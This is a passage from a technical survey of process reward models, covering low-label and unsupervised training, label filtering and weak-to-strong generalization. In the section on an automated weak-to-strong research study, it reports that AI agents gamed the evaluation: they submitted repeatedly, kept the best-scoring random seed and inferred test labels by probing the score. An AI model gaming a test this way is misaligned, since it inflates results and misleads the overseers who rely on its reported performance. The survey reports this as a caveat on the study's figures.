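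None of this deals with actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email. DataPRM's lowest score is for mistakes that ruin the task, which is a different matter. An agent could delete someone's records and still answer the question correctly. DataPRM also sees the result of each step before scoring it, which is too late to prevent damage. For these actions, the score has to come first, and the threshold should depend on what is at stake. If an action has probability $p$ of being acceptable, a mistake costs $L$ and asking a person costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

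$$(1-p)L>c$$

With $p=0.95$, the agent should ask if a mistake would be a thousand times as bad as asking, but not if it would be only ten times as bad. High stakes also make the borrowed prior more dangerous. If a mistake would be fifty times as bad as asking, the agent should ask when the true risk is 5%, but it will go ahead without asking if the PRM's estimate is 1%.

### What a few local labels can repair

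A different error rate is the easiest problem to fix. About 90% of the labelled steps in VersaPRM's training data are correct, compared with 73% in PRM800K. Fifty randomly chosen labels from the new subject would estimate a rate of 90% with a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to adjust a threshold. Shrinkage can reduce the number of labels needed if the new subject is exchangeable with the old ones, but it doesn't change the ranking of steps within the subject.

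Labels are harder to transfer when the new subject has new kinds of error. Five of MedPRMBench's 14 error types, including missed safety checks and invented patient data, have no counterpart in the mathematics benchmark it extends. Local labels help here only if they include such errors. Keeping the training examples with missed safety checks, instead of removing them, raised the medical PRM's detection of these errors by 20.2 points, but also raised false alarms on clean traces by 1.6 points. The full training set covered 6,870 questions, far more than a few local labels. If an error type affects 2% of steps, 50 random labels have a 36% chance of missing it, so someone would have to look for examples deliberately.

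Sometimes the new setting defines a correct step differently. Zeng and colleagues told their labelling model to mark hard-to-verify steps as bad, even if they were true. A few local labels can reveal such a difference, because the PRM and the experts will keep disagreeing in the same way. If the scorer follows written instructions, stating the new rule may then be enough. When Zeng and colleagues removed both the definitions and the correct answers from the labelling prompt, agreement on clean traces fell from 83% to 7%, although it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the definitions. A PRM that only outputs numbers would need retraining on labels that follow the new rule.

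A change in the model that writes the traces can also make old labels less useful. Zhu and colleagues show three models solving the same problem in different ways. GPT-4o analyses and calculates, a large Qwen model sets up equations, and a small one tries out possibilities. A small labelled sample from the new model can show whether the PRM now scores steps too strictly or too leniently. The sample probably can't train the PRM to judge an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and it goes out of date when the model changes again.

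## How few step labels does a capable model need?

Labels from another subject give limited help, and they go out of date when the model that writes the traces changes. A pretrained language model offers a broader prior, because it can give some indication of whether a step is plausible in almost any subject. Recent methods use this ability to build a PRM with about 8,000 expert step labels, or in some cases none.

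Papers on these methods claim that a method needs fewer expert labels, fewer automatic labels, or less computation. These claims are easy to confuse, and most of the methods below reduce only one or two of the three.

### Training a PRM with no labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM called uPRM at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) without step labels or correct answers. They start with a language model that reads a trace one step at a time and answers "+" for a correct step or "−" for an incorrect one. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$, rescaled to sum to one. To score the guess that the first error is at step $j$, the method writes "+" after every earlier step and "−" after step $j$, then computes

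$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

For the guess that a trace has no error, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all its steps.

Suppose the model gives "−" probabilities of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.20 to the three steps of the 16/64 trace. The probability that step 2 is the first error is then 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.67, and the probability that there is no error is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.23. This is the earlier calculation of where the first error falls, with the model's "−" probability for each step replacing the fixed risk $\lambda_t$.

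uPRM's training scores about 13 traces together, whereas a simple judge would pick the highest-scoring guess for each trace separately. The training joins the traces, each with its guessed labels, into one long text and averages their scores. When the model assesses the fifth trace, it can use the first four and their guessed labels as worked examples. Guesses close to the truth are meant to raise one another's scores, because language models often judge several cases together more reliably than one at a time.

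Thirteen traces of six steps allow about 97 billion combinations of guesses, so the method can't try them all. A PRM built on the same language model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) proposes a first-error position for each trace, and reinforcement learning rewards proposals with a high joint score. A bonus for spread-out predictions keeps them from narrowing too early. The predictions collapsed to near certainty within 400 of the 1,000 training updates when the bonus was weak, and stayed almost uniform when it was strong. After training, uPRM scores each trace separately.

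### When every trace gets the same label

The joint score can become very high when every trace has the same label, regardless of where the real errors are. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this happen both when every trace was marked error-free and when every trace was marked wrong at its first step. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so after a dozen traces labeled only "+", another "+" looks likely whatever the next step contains.

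An appendix gives a correction, which subtracts a penalty when too many traces have one of these two extreme labels. A trace with $T_n$ steps has a weight of $W_n=1+\log\sqrt{T_n+1}$, so long traces count for somewhat more. If $E$ is the set of traces with extreme labels, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{N}\max\left(0,\ \sum_{n\in E}W_n-0.75\sum_{n=1}^{N}W_n\right)$$

With 13 traces of equal length, the average score starts to fall only at the tenth extreme label. If all 13 six-step traces have extreme labels, the average score falls by 0.49, which is like cutting the probability of each trace's labels by 39%.

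The penalty is itself a small population-level prior, because it assumes that at least a quarter of traces contain an error that first appears after step 1. That is reasonable for uPRM's training traces, which come from PRM800K, because that dataset's collectors favoured convincing wrong solutions. It would be false for a strong model that errs in one trace in twenty, and the penalty would then train the PRM to flag errors that aren't there. Changing the 75% threshold made no significant difference, but every training run used PRM800K traces.

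The correction also can't help with a mistake that the model accepts every time. If the model labels cancelling digits as valid in all 13 traces, those labels are consistent and score well.

### What uPRM can and cannot detect

The table compares uPRM on ProcessBench with the same language model used as a judge, which scores each trace separately.

| | Grade school (GSM8K) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
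|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The improvement is large and consistent, but this judge is a weak baseline because it has to answer "+" or "−" without reasoning first. uPRM averages 48.4. A PRM with half as many parameters, trained on PRM800K's human labels, averages 56.5, though it started from a model specialised in mathematics. On the two hardest sets, uPRM located only about a third of the errors. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may lag behind the best supervised PRMs at this task.

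They put more weight on best-of-N selection. Choosing among eight solutions to each problem, uPRM averaged 60.1% on three maths benchmarks. A supervised PRM with the same model and traces, but trained on the human labels, averaged 60.0%. This is only weak evidence that the human labels added nothing, because the test barely separates one PRM from another. All ten PRMs in the comparison averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd's PRM tied with one trained on PRM800K at 60.4%, although Math-Shepherd's labels produce far worse scores on ProcessBench. The PRMs could have scored up to 69.1%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

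uPRM's scores do contain useful information. When a much weaker model (Llama-3.2-1B) wrote the solutions, a search guided by uPRM beat majority voting by 6.9 points with 256 samples. Gadetsky and colleagues also used uPRM as a training reward, where it was harder to exploit than its supervised twin.

uPRM saves labels but not computation. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the supervised twin.

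### Letting the model write out its checks

A model can usually judge a step better if it first writes out its reasoning. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses this to produce training labels without experts or correct answers. A language model writes 16 independent checks of each trace, and the majority verdict on each step becomes its label. A PRM then trains on one check that matches the majority on every step.

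With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the checker and the starting point for the PRM, this method scored 65.1 on ProcessBench, or 61.8 with a single check per trace. uPRM, which used the same language model and also no labels, scored 48.4. The training problems were different, but most of the gap probably comes from the written reasoning. So a zero-label result depends heavily on how a method draws on the model's knowledge.

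A larger checker, with 32 billion parameters, raised the score to 67.5. A single check with access to the correct answer scored slightly lower, at 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biases the checker toward passing flawed steps when the final answer is right. In the 16/64 trace, for example, knowing that 0.25 is correct makes it easier to overlook the cancelled 6s.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The majority verdict of the 16 checks agreed with their labels on 89% of these steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If the checks made mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. So on many of the steps where the majority disagreed with the researchers, most of the checks are probably making the same mistake, although some of the disagreement may come from errors in the researchers' labels. Adding more checks of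 the same kind would not fix the shared mistakes.

ScalePRM replaces expert work with a lot of computation. Its 64,000 traces needed about a million written checks.

### A thousand checks that match expert labels

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a small number of expert labels to improve written checks. They asked a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept a check only if it was reasonably short, followed the required format and matched the human label on every step. They then fine-tuned a model on 1,000 such checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels, to produce a PRM called ThinkPRM.

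ThinkPRM used about 1% as many labels as an ordinary PRM trained from the same starting model on all 712,000, and it scored up to 8 points higher on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 percentage points on physics questions (about seven of 86) and 4.5 on programming problems (about nine of 200).

The 8,000 labels probably taught the model very little mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning models often tried to solve the problem themselves, repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or never gave a usable verdict. Changing a few words in the instructions could move the score by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning mostly fixed these problems and raised the score of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by more than 70 points. A gain that large from so few examples suggests that the model had mainly been failing to finish the task.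 The smaller models also learned from checks written by a much larger one, and the label count doesn't include that help.

Khalifa and colleagues kept only checks that agreed with the expert labels, so cases where the model was consistently wrong never entered the training data. If every check accepts the cancelled 6s, none matches the expert label and the example is dropped. Filtering this way selects good examples of what the model can already do, but it can't correct mistakes the model makes every time. The count of 8,000 also includes only labels on the checks they kept. Rejecting the others took labels too, so a team starting from nothing would probably need more.

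Step labels were still useful. Khalifa and colleagues trained one PRM on 128,000 checks whose final verdict matched the outcome, and it was clearly worse than a PRM trained on 65,000 checks filtered by step labels. The PRM trained on 65,000 checks also beat the one trained on the original 1,000. So 1% of the labels was enough to beat an ordinary PRM, but using more of them improved the results further.

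ThinkPRM shifts much of the computation from training to use. Fine-tuning the largest version took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, but the model writes roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, while an ordinary PRM only reads the trace. At 3,000 tokens per check, choosing among 16 solutions requires writing 48,000 tokens. ThinkPRM's scores also tend to cluster near 0 and 1, and after it marks one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps incorrect.

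### Cheaper automatic labels

If the correct answer is known, a model's probabilities can replace the repeated continuations behind rollout labels. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer $A$ compared with $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}$$

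Here $q$ is the question and $s_i$ is the step. The method, called CPMI, uses four wrong answers per question. It only processes the answers and doesn't write new solutions, so it took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens than making rollout labels with eight continuations.

The wrong answers are essential. The first term alone separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.419, which is worse than guessing, while both terms together gave 0.765. One likely reason the first term does poorly alone is that a step can make every possible answer more probable just by bringing the text closer to an answer.

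CPMI shares the main weakness of outcome labels, which is that an invalid step can score well if it leads to the right answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 with the step "cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4", and this raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.80 and lowers the probability of each wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.03. The step then scores 1.39 + 1.20, or about 2.6, near the top of the usual range of −3 to 3.

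On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on CPMI labels averaged 34.6, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels. Using a rollout label for the first step and CPMI labels for the rest raised the average to 36.8. These scores are low for a PRM built on Qwen3-4B-Base, since the instruction-tuned version of that model scored 63.8 in the TIPS experiments when simply asked to check the solutions. Lee and colleagues also chose the threshold for each PRM that scored best on the test set, so the evaluation itself relied on expert labels.

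Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, use a similar idea that also suits programming, where many different answers can be correct. Their method, MCNIG, first samples many complete solutions and sorts their answers into a correct set $C$ and an incorrect set $W$. Let $I_i(y)$ be the log-probability of answer $y$ after the first $i$ steps of a trace. The lead of the best correct answer is

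$$D_i=\max_{y\in C}I_i(y)-\max_{y\in W}I_i(y)$$

and step $i$ gets the label "correct" if $D_i-D_0$ is above a threshold. The difference is measured from the start of the trace, so a serious mistake can also lower the labels of later steps. The method needs a reliable way to sort the answers, such as a maths checker, unit tests or running a database query.

Math-Shepherd generates new continuations from every step to the end, so its compute grows with the square of the number of steps. MCNIG only processes the sampled answers again after each step, so its compute grows linearly. In Royer and colleagues' comparison, MCNIG processed 110 million tokens, against 820 million for OmegaPRM (which uses binary search to find the first error) and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd.

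The resulting PRM scored 73.2 on ProcessBench with 8 billion parameters and 75.1 with 14 billion. These scores are far above CPMI's, but the formula may explain little of the gap, because Royer and colleagues used larger models and trained on 1.49 million traces instead of 80,000. This PRM therefore used a very large number of labels, though MCNIG makes them easy to produce.

For selecting answers, the step labels added almost nothing to the outcome labels. Across seven benchmarks, the eight-billion-parameter PRM averaged 62.3% and an ORM from the same base model averaged 62.1%. The PRM had a clearer advantage on physics problems from outside the training data, where it scored 14.7% and the ORM scored 10.4%.

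Reference solutions can also reduce the compute needed to label steps automatically. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a language model compares all the steps of a trace with a worked solution in one pass. This used less than half as many tokens as a search-based method, and the resulting PRM generalised to ProcessBench with about 16% as many training samples as other PRMs. But someone has to write the worked solutions, so the method partly replaces expert labelling with other expert work.

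### Training on a tenth of the labels

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* asks how much of a large set of rollout labels a PRM needs. The full set has 565,000 traces about problems with images, and 3.17 million labelled steps. The researchers rank traces by

$$\left[p(1-p)+0.05\right]R$$

where $p$ is the share of steps with the label "correct", and $R$ is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. The first factor favours traces with both correct and incorrect steps, which make up only about 8% of the data. The second avoids traces whose "correct" labels depend on a few lucky continuations. A trace with $p=0.6$ and $R=0.8$ scores 0.23, while one with no incorrect steps and $R=0.95$ scores only 0.05.

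One base model scored 65.46 on a test with human step labels when trained on the top 10% of traces, compared with 65.12 when trained on the full set. Another needed about 25% of the traces to match the full set. Training on the selected 25% also gave slightly better results than the full set for best-of-16 selection on all four benchmarks tested.

This saves training computation but no labelling, because the ranking needs rollout labels for all 565,000 traces. The results for random subsets are better evidence of how many labels are necessary, because the discarded traces wouldn't need labels. Training on a random 5% of traces achieved 86% of the full improvement over the untrained model in one case, but only 24% in the other. Training on a random 25% achieved 86% and 93%. Much of this dataset therefore seems redundant, but a team couldn't safely assume beforehand that 5% would be enough.

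### Which saving matters?

The table sets out what each method needs for training.

| Method | Expert step labels | Correct answers needed? | Automatic labels | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uPRM | None | No | None made in advance | About 29% more training time than its supervised twin |
| ScalePRM | None | No | 64,000 traces, 16 checks each | Heavy labelling |
| ThinkPRM | About 8,000 | No | 1,000 selected checks | Light training, expensive use |
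| CPMI | None | Yes | 80,000 traces | 84% less labelling time than rollouts |
| MCNIG | None | Yes | 1.49 million traces | 98% fewer labelling tokens than Math-Shepherd |
| Selected multimodal data | None | Yes | All 565,000 traces | About a tenth of the training |

Automatic labels already take fairly little compute when a program can check the answers, and CPMI and MCNIG reduce that compute further. These methods are of little use for a medical judgement or an open-ended agent task with no answer key. For those tasks, it is more important to reduce the number of expert labels needed.

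ThinkPRM's reduction could make a practical difference there. Annotators in *Counsel* needed 20 to 30 minutes per trace to label agent runs. At that rate, labelling 1,000 traces would take about 330 to 500 hours, while the 98,000 traces behind the ordinary PRM would take at least 32,000 hours. But ThinkPRM's labels were for competition mathematics, where the base model could already produce many correct checks. If a model's checks matched the experts' on only one trace in ten, a team might have to label 10,000 traces to keep 1,000, and the discarded traces would be the ones where the model most needed correcting.

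Even a PRM trained without labels needs some for testing. Gadetsky and colleagues could tell that uPRM missed most errors on the hardest problems only because experts had already labelled ProcessBench. In a new subject, a team would need about 100 expert-labelled faulty traces to estimate a similar detection rate to within nine percentage points.

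## Can a strong model learn more than its weak labels contain?

A capable pretrained model often ends up more accurate than the weaker model whose labels it learned from, even though a model that fit those labels perfectly would repeat their mistakes. This effect is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

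They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A large model then trained on these weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives its *ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that Qwen-14B outperformed GPT-2 on science questions after training on GPT-2's labels. GPT-2 was 64.7% accurate, and Qwen-14B reached 77.9%, against a ceiling of 93.4%. It therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between GPT-2's accuracy and that ceiling, or 46%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the same procedure recovered only 4% of the gap.

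Burns and colleagues found similar variation. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. For predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, recovery was only about 10%. Of their tasks, this one is probably the closest to training a PRM.

The usual explanation is that the strong model has already learned how to do the task, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified network, where weak labels bring out a feature that the strong model learned in pretraining. So the strong model can learn more than its labels contain, but the extra knowledge comes from what it learned from other text, which is a population-level prior. If it never learned what makes a step valid in some subject, weak labels can't bring that knowledge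 out.

Burns and colleagues recovered more of the gap by letting the student disagree with its teacher. Their *confidence loss* trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own prediction, after rounding that prediction to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. With equal weights, the target is (0.3 + 1)/2, or 0.65, which still favors "true". This loss raised typical recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80%, but it also preserves the student's confident mistakes. In Lang, Huang and Li's tests on BoolQ, Qwen-14B trained with this loss scored 62.2%, below the 64.9% of its GPT-2 teacher.

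These results may not apply to human supervisors, for two reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. The pretraining data also contained many examples of people doing the tasks tested well, but it may lack such examples for tasks that people can't do.

### Which mistakes the student corrects

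In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain when this should happen. Two examples are neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, such as being paraphrases. A student is *robust* if it gives neighbours the same label. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student can't fit the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong, so it fits the labels better overall by ignoring that one.

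The theory measures this with an *expansion* number $c$. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right. If the set contains a share $s$ of all correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a share $cs$ of the mislabelled ones. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate and $\rho$ the share of examples on which the student is not robust. Then, if the student fits the weak labels reasonably well,

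$$\text{err}(f,y)\ \le\ \text{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

where $\text{err}(f,y)$ is how often the student is wrong and $\text{err}(f,\tilde y)$ is how often it disagrees with the weak labels. With $c=0$ and $\rho=0$, the bound says only that the student's errors can't exceed its disagreements with the teacher plus the teacher's errors, which is true of any classifier. A larger $c$ lowers the bound, and it can fall below $\alpha$.

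Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a simple classifier built on sentence embeddings.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Expansion $c$ | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
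| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews and none, on balance, on positive ones. (The bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.)

The pattern of the teacher's errors matters more than their number. Suppose a model labels a step by majority vote among 20 close neighbours that share its true label, and the teacher mislabels 20% of all steps. If the mistakes are random, the chance that most of the neighbours have the wrong label is about 0.06%. If the teacher instead always mislabels one kind of step, and this step and its neighbours are of that kind, all 20 labels are wrong.

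The error of cancelling the 6s in 16/64 can fit either pattern, depending on the teacher. Rollouts label the step correct in 16/64, but cancelling digits works for only a handful of two-digit fractions. Rollouts will usually label the same move incorrect in other fractions, and those labels can outweigh the one from the lucky case. An AI judge that treats cancelling digits as valid will label the move correct in every fraction, and the student will learn the mistake.

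Population-level priors tend to make the same mistake across similar cases, because they apply the same expectation to all of them. For example, a process reward model trained on mathematics will probably overlook most missed safety checks. Adding more weak labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the new examples have the same wrong label as the similar ones already in the data.

A student can end up copying even its teacher's scattered mistakes if it trains too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses simplified data with easy and hard clues. The teacher can use only the easy clues and has to guess when an example contains only hard ones. Examples with both kinds get mostly correct labels, so they teach the student to use the hard clues as well. With plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero test error while still disagreeing with some of the weak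 labels. But in experiments, training the student until it fitted every weak label raised its test error to about the teacher's level.

Burns and colleagues saw the same thing in language models. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but they needed correct labels to find that point. A team with a few expert labels could use some of them to decide when to stop.

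### Filtering and refining weak labels

One way to keep a strong model from copying mistakes is to drop doubtful labels before training. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each maths question ten times and kept only the questions where one answer was common enough. They trained the strong model on these, had it answer the discarded questions, and added its consistent answers to the training set for a second round.

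With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the teacher and Llama 3 70B as the student, PGR on grade-school problems rose from 7% to 99% after filtering, and to 121% after the second round. PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is itself a trained model, and the reference solutions it learned from may not be the best training material. The underlying change in accuracy was less dramatic, from 75.2% to 81.5%, which implies a gap of only about 5.6 points between teacher and ceiling. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.1 points, or 20 points of PGR.

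Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate but left easier questions. On the MATH dataset, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability questions fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student got worse when filtering went beyond a certain threshold. The second round brought back many of the lost questions. Neither round removes a mistake that the teacher makes in all ten answers.

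Lang, Huang and Li let the student decide when to ignore its teacher. They train the strong model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly, using a different dataset with known answers. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it uses the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

$$\text{new label}=0.9\times\text{weak label}+0.1\times\text{neighbours' average}$$

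This changes the verdict only in close cases. When the neighbours average 0.10, a weak label of 0.54 falls to 0.496, just below the threshold of one half, while a label of 0.70 falls to 0.64 and stays above it.

The method raised recovery on the science questions from 46% to 65%. Most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring the teacher selectively. On a commonsense reading test with a stronger teacher, recovery was 45% with the full method. It fell to 38% without the neighbour adjustment and to 21% without the student's prediction of its own success.

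*Label refinement* makes more use of the strong model by asking it to write new labels after seeing some weak ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, show why the new labels can stay biased. In their analysis, a strong model's answers blend several *concepts*, or ways of doing the task, and the weak labels indicate which one is wanted. The new labels follow concept $k$ with probability

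$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k')$$

where $q(k'\mid x)$ is how often concept $k'$ really applies to input $x$, and $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the chance that the model infers $k$ when $k'$ was meant.

For example, "is this step valid?" and "does this step lead to the right answer?" usually have the same answer, so the weak labels may not show which question the model should answer. Suppose the model infers the first question 80% of the time and the second 20%. Then about 20% of its new labels for the cancelled 6s will be "correct". Generating a million more labels would not change that share, because the model would still infer the second question 20% of the time. Showing the model more weak labels at once may help, but not if their mistakes make the wrong question fit the labels better.

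Training directly on weak labels is biased too, because the student learns a compromise between its old behaviour and the teacher's mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an idealised method can avoid both problems. The method separates the concepts in each model, finds the strong model's version of the concept that the weak labels reflect, and uses only that version.

They tried a rough form of this to give GPT-4o-mini a particular persona, using smaller models as teachers. Training on weak labels made its answers less accurate, and refinement transferred the persona only partly. The new method transferred it fully without reducing accuracy. But a persona is easy to recognise in text. Separating valid steps from plausible ones is probably much harder, and the method would have nothing to select in a model with no sound concept of validity in the subject.

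### The strongest results so far

AI agents found the methods that produced the highest recovery yet on chat preferences, the kind of task where Burns and colleagues recovered only 10%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

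One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's embeddings, judged partly by whether neighbouring examples have the same label. Another, which reached 0.78, uses Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's initial prediction, as the prior, with the weak label, as evidence, based on an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on each example. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on such examples. The odds for A become (0.7/0.3) × (0.4/0.6), or 1.56 to 1, so A still has a 61% chance of being better.

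The 0.97 is probably somewhat optimistic. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some kept whichever random seed scored best, and some worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The best method carried over to checking maths and code. Another worked on maths but failed on code, where the strong model's initial predictions were much less accurate.

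In a more realistic test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the method based on Bayes' rule improved results by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that better prompting would help. Weak-to-strong training can close nearly the whole gap on a benchmark, but these gains have not yet carried over to a production model.

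### DC-W2S: weak labels on reasoning steps

Chat preferences and exam questions get one label each. Chan and colleagues ran the closest test with step labels, in their work on how suppressing one gene affects the activity of another. They trained a four-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) on traces about three human cell lines and tested it on a fourth, RPE1.

Each step had six weak labels. Three came from Qwen3-32B, which judged the step with no background material, with facts about the genes, and with those facts plus worked examples. The other three came from rollouts by smaller Qwen3 models, where a step counted as correct if at least half of eight continuations reached the true answer. The majority label became the training label.

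*Self-consensus* measures how far the six sources agree on a step, as one minus the variance of their labels. It is 1 if all six agree, 0.86 if one differs and 0.75 if they split evenly. *Neighbourhood consensus* is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Because steps with similar wording can involve different biology, a refined version uses only steps about similar genes, judged for example by their protein sequences or by microscope images of cells in which the gene was suppressed.

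These two measures divide the steps into four groups. Chan and colleagues tested each group by *masking* the other three, so that the training loss ignored their labels. The table shows the final-answer F1 scores on RPE1 when the resulting PRMs chose among eight traces per question.

| Group | Sources agree on the step | Sources agree on its neighbours | F1 alone | F1 with P1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
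| P1 | Yes | Yes | 63.4 | – |
| P2 | Yes | No | 60.6 | 64.2 |
| P3 | No | Yes | 57.5 | 64.7 |
| P4 | No | No | 52.4 | 64.2 |

P1 is clearly the most useful group. Its labels, about 62% of the total, did nearly as well as the full set. Chan and colleagues emphasise that P3 helps most when added to P1, but P4, which has no consensus of either kind, helped only half a point less. The benefit may therefore come from any extra variety.

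*Balanced sampling* selects whole traces, unlike masking, which selects among labels. It adds one trace at a time, favouring the group whose share of the selected steps is furthest below a quarter, so that easy P1 steps don't dominate.

| How the answer was chosen on RPE1 | Training traces | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | 55.6 |
| PRMs trained on PRM800K | – | about 57.5 |
| PRM with one source of weak labels | 351,000 | 62.0 |
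| PRM with all six sources | 351,000 | 64.0 |
| PRM with all six sources, balanced sampling | 100,000 | about 64.5 |

(An appendix gives 68.5 for RPE1, but that is the average over all four cell lines.)

Local weak labels were clearly better than expert labels from mathematics. The selected 100,000 traces did about as well as the full set, so selection reduced training without losing accuracy. It didn't reduce labelling, because the method needs all six labels on every step to measure consensus. For 4.2 million steps, the rollouts alone require about 100 million continuations. The comparison between the selected sets and the full set also varied by test. When a different model wrote the RPE1 traces, the full set scored 70.6 and the selected sets 68.4 and 69.7. On a separate task about genes and disease, the selected sets were up to one percentage point more accurate, a difference of at most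 three questions.

It is less clear that the PRM learned more than its labels contained. It chose much better answers than Qwen3-32B did as a judge (68.5 against 50.7 on average across the cell lines), and Chan and colleagues present this as a student overtaking its teacher. But the judge saw the true final answer when it labelled the training steps, and presumably not when it chose among test answers. The rollout labels also depended on the true answer, so the PRM learned from information that the judge lacked in the comparison. When a four-billion-parameter judge replaced the 32-billion-parameter one, the PRM's average was almost unchanged at 68.6, which fits the idea that the true answers supplied much of the useful signal.

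Neighbourhood consensus also can't reveal a mistake that all six sources share. It measures whether the sources agree on each nearby step, and doesn't compare the labels of different steps. If all six accept the same invented pathway whenever it leads to the right answer, those steps go into P1, the most trusted group. The paper extends Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's bound to reasoning steps, but the proof assumes that consensus correctly estimates the chance that a label is right, and a shared mistake violates that assumption.

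The experiments also include no expert step labels. Every score evaluates final answers, so a PRM could do well by learning which genes tend to affect each other, without checking the reasoning. The results therefore don't show how often the PRM would give a high score to a correct guess supported by an invented pathway, the danger Chan and colleagues set out to address.

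## Do process reward models mistake typical-looking steps for correct ones?

Any PRM that learns from other cases could mistake an invented explanation for a sound one, in biology or any other field. In mathematics, most ordinary-looking steps are correct, so a PRM could do well by measuring only how ordinary a step looks.

Suppose 80 of 100 steps look typical and 70 of those are correct, while 5 of the 20 unusual steps are correct. A scorer that accepts every typical step and rejects every unusual one judges 85 of the 100 steps correctly. It wrongly accepts the 10 typical steps that are incorrect and wrongly rejects the 5 unusual steps that are correct.

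A test of whether a scorer accepts wrong steps because they look typical has to compare them with wrong steps that look odd, since a scorer that accepts many wrong steps may simply accept nearly everything. A test of whether it rejects correct steps because they look unusual should compare conventional and unconventional correct solutions to the same problem. This second test should also include wrong steps, because otherwise a scorer could pass by accepting everything.

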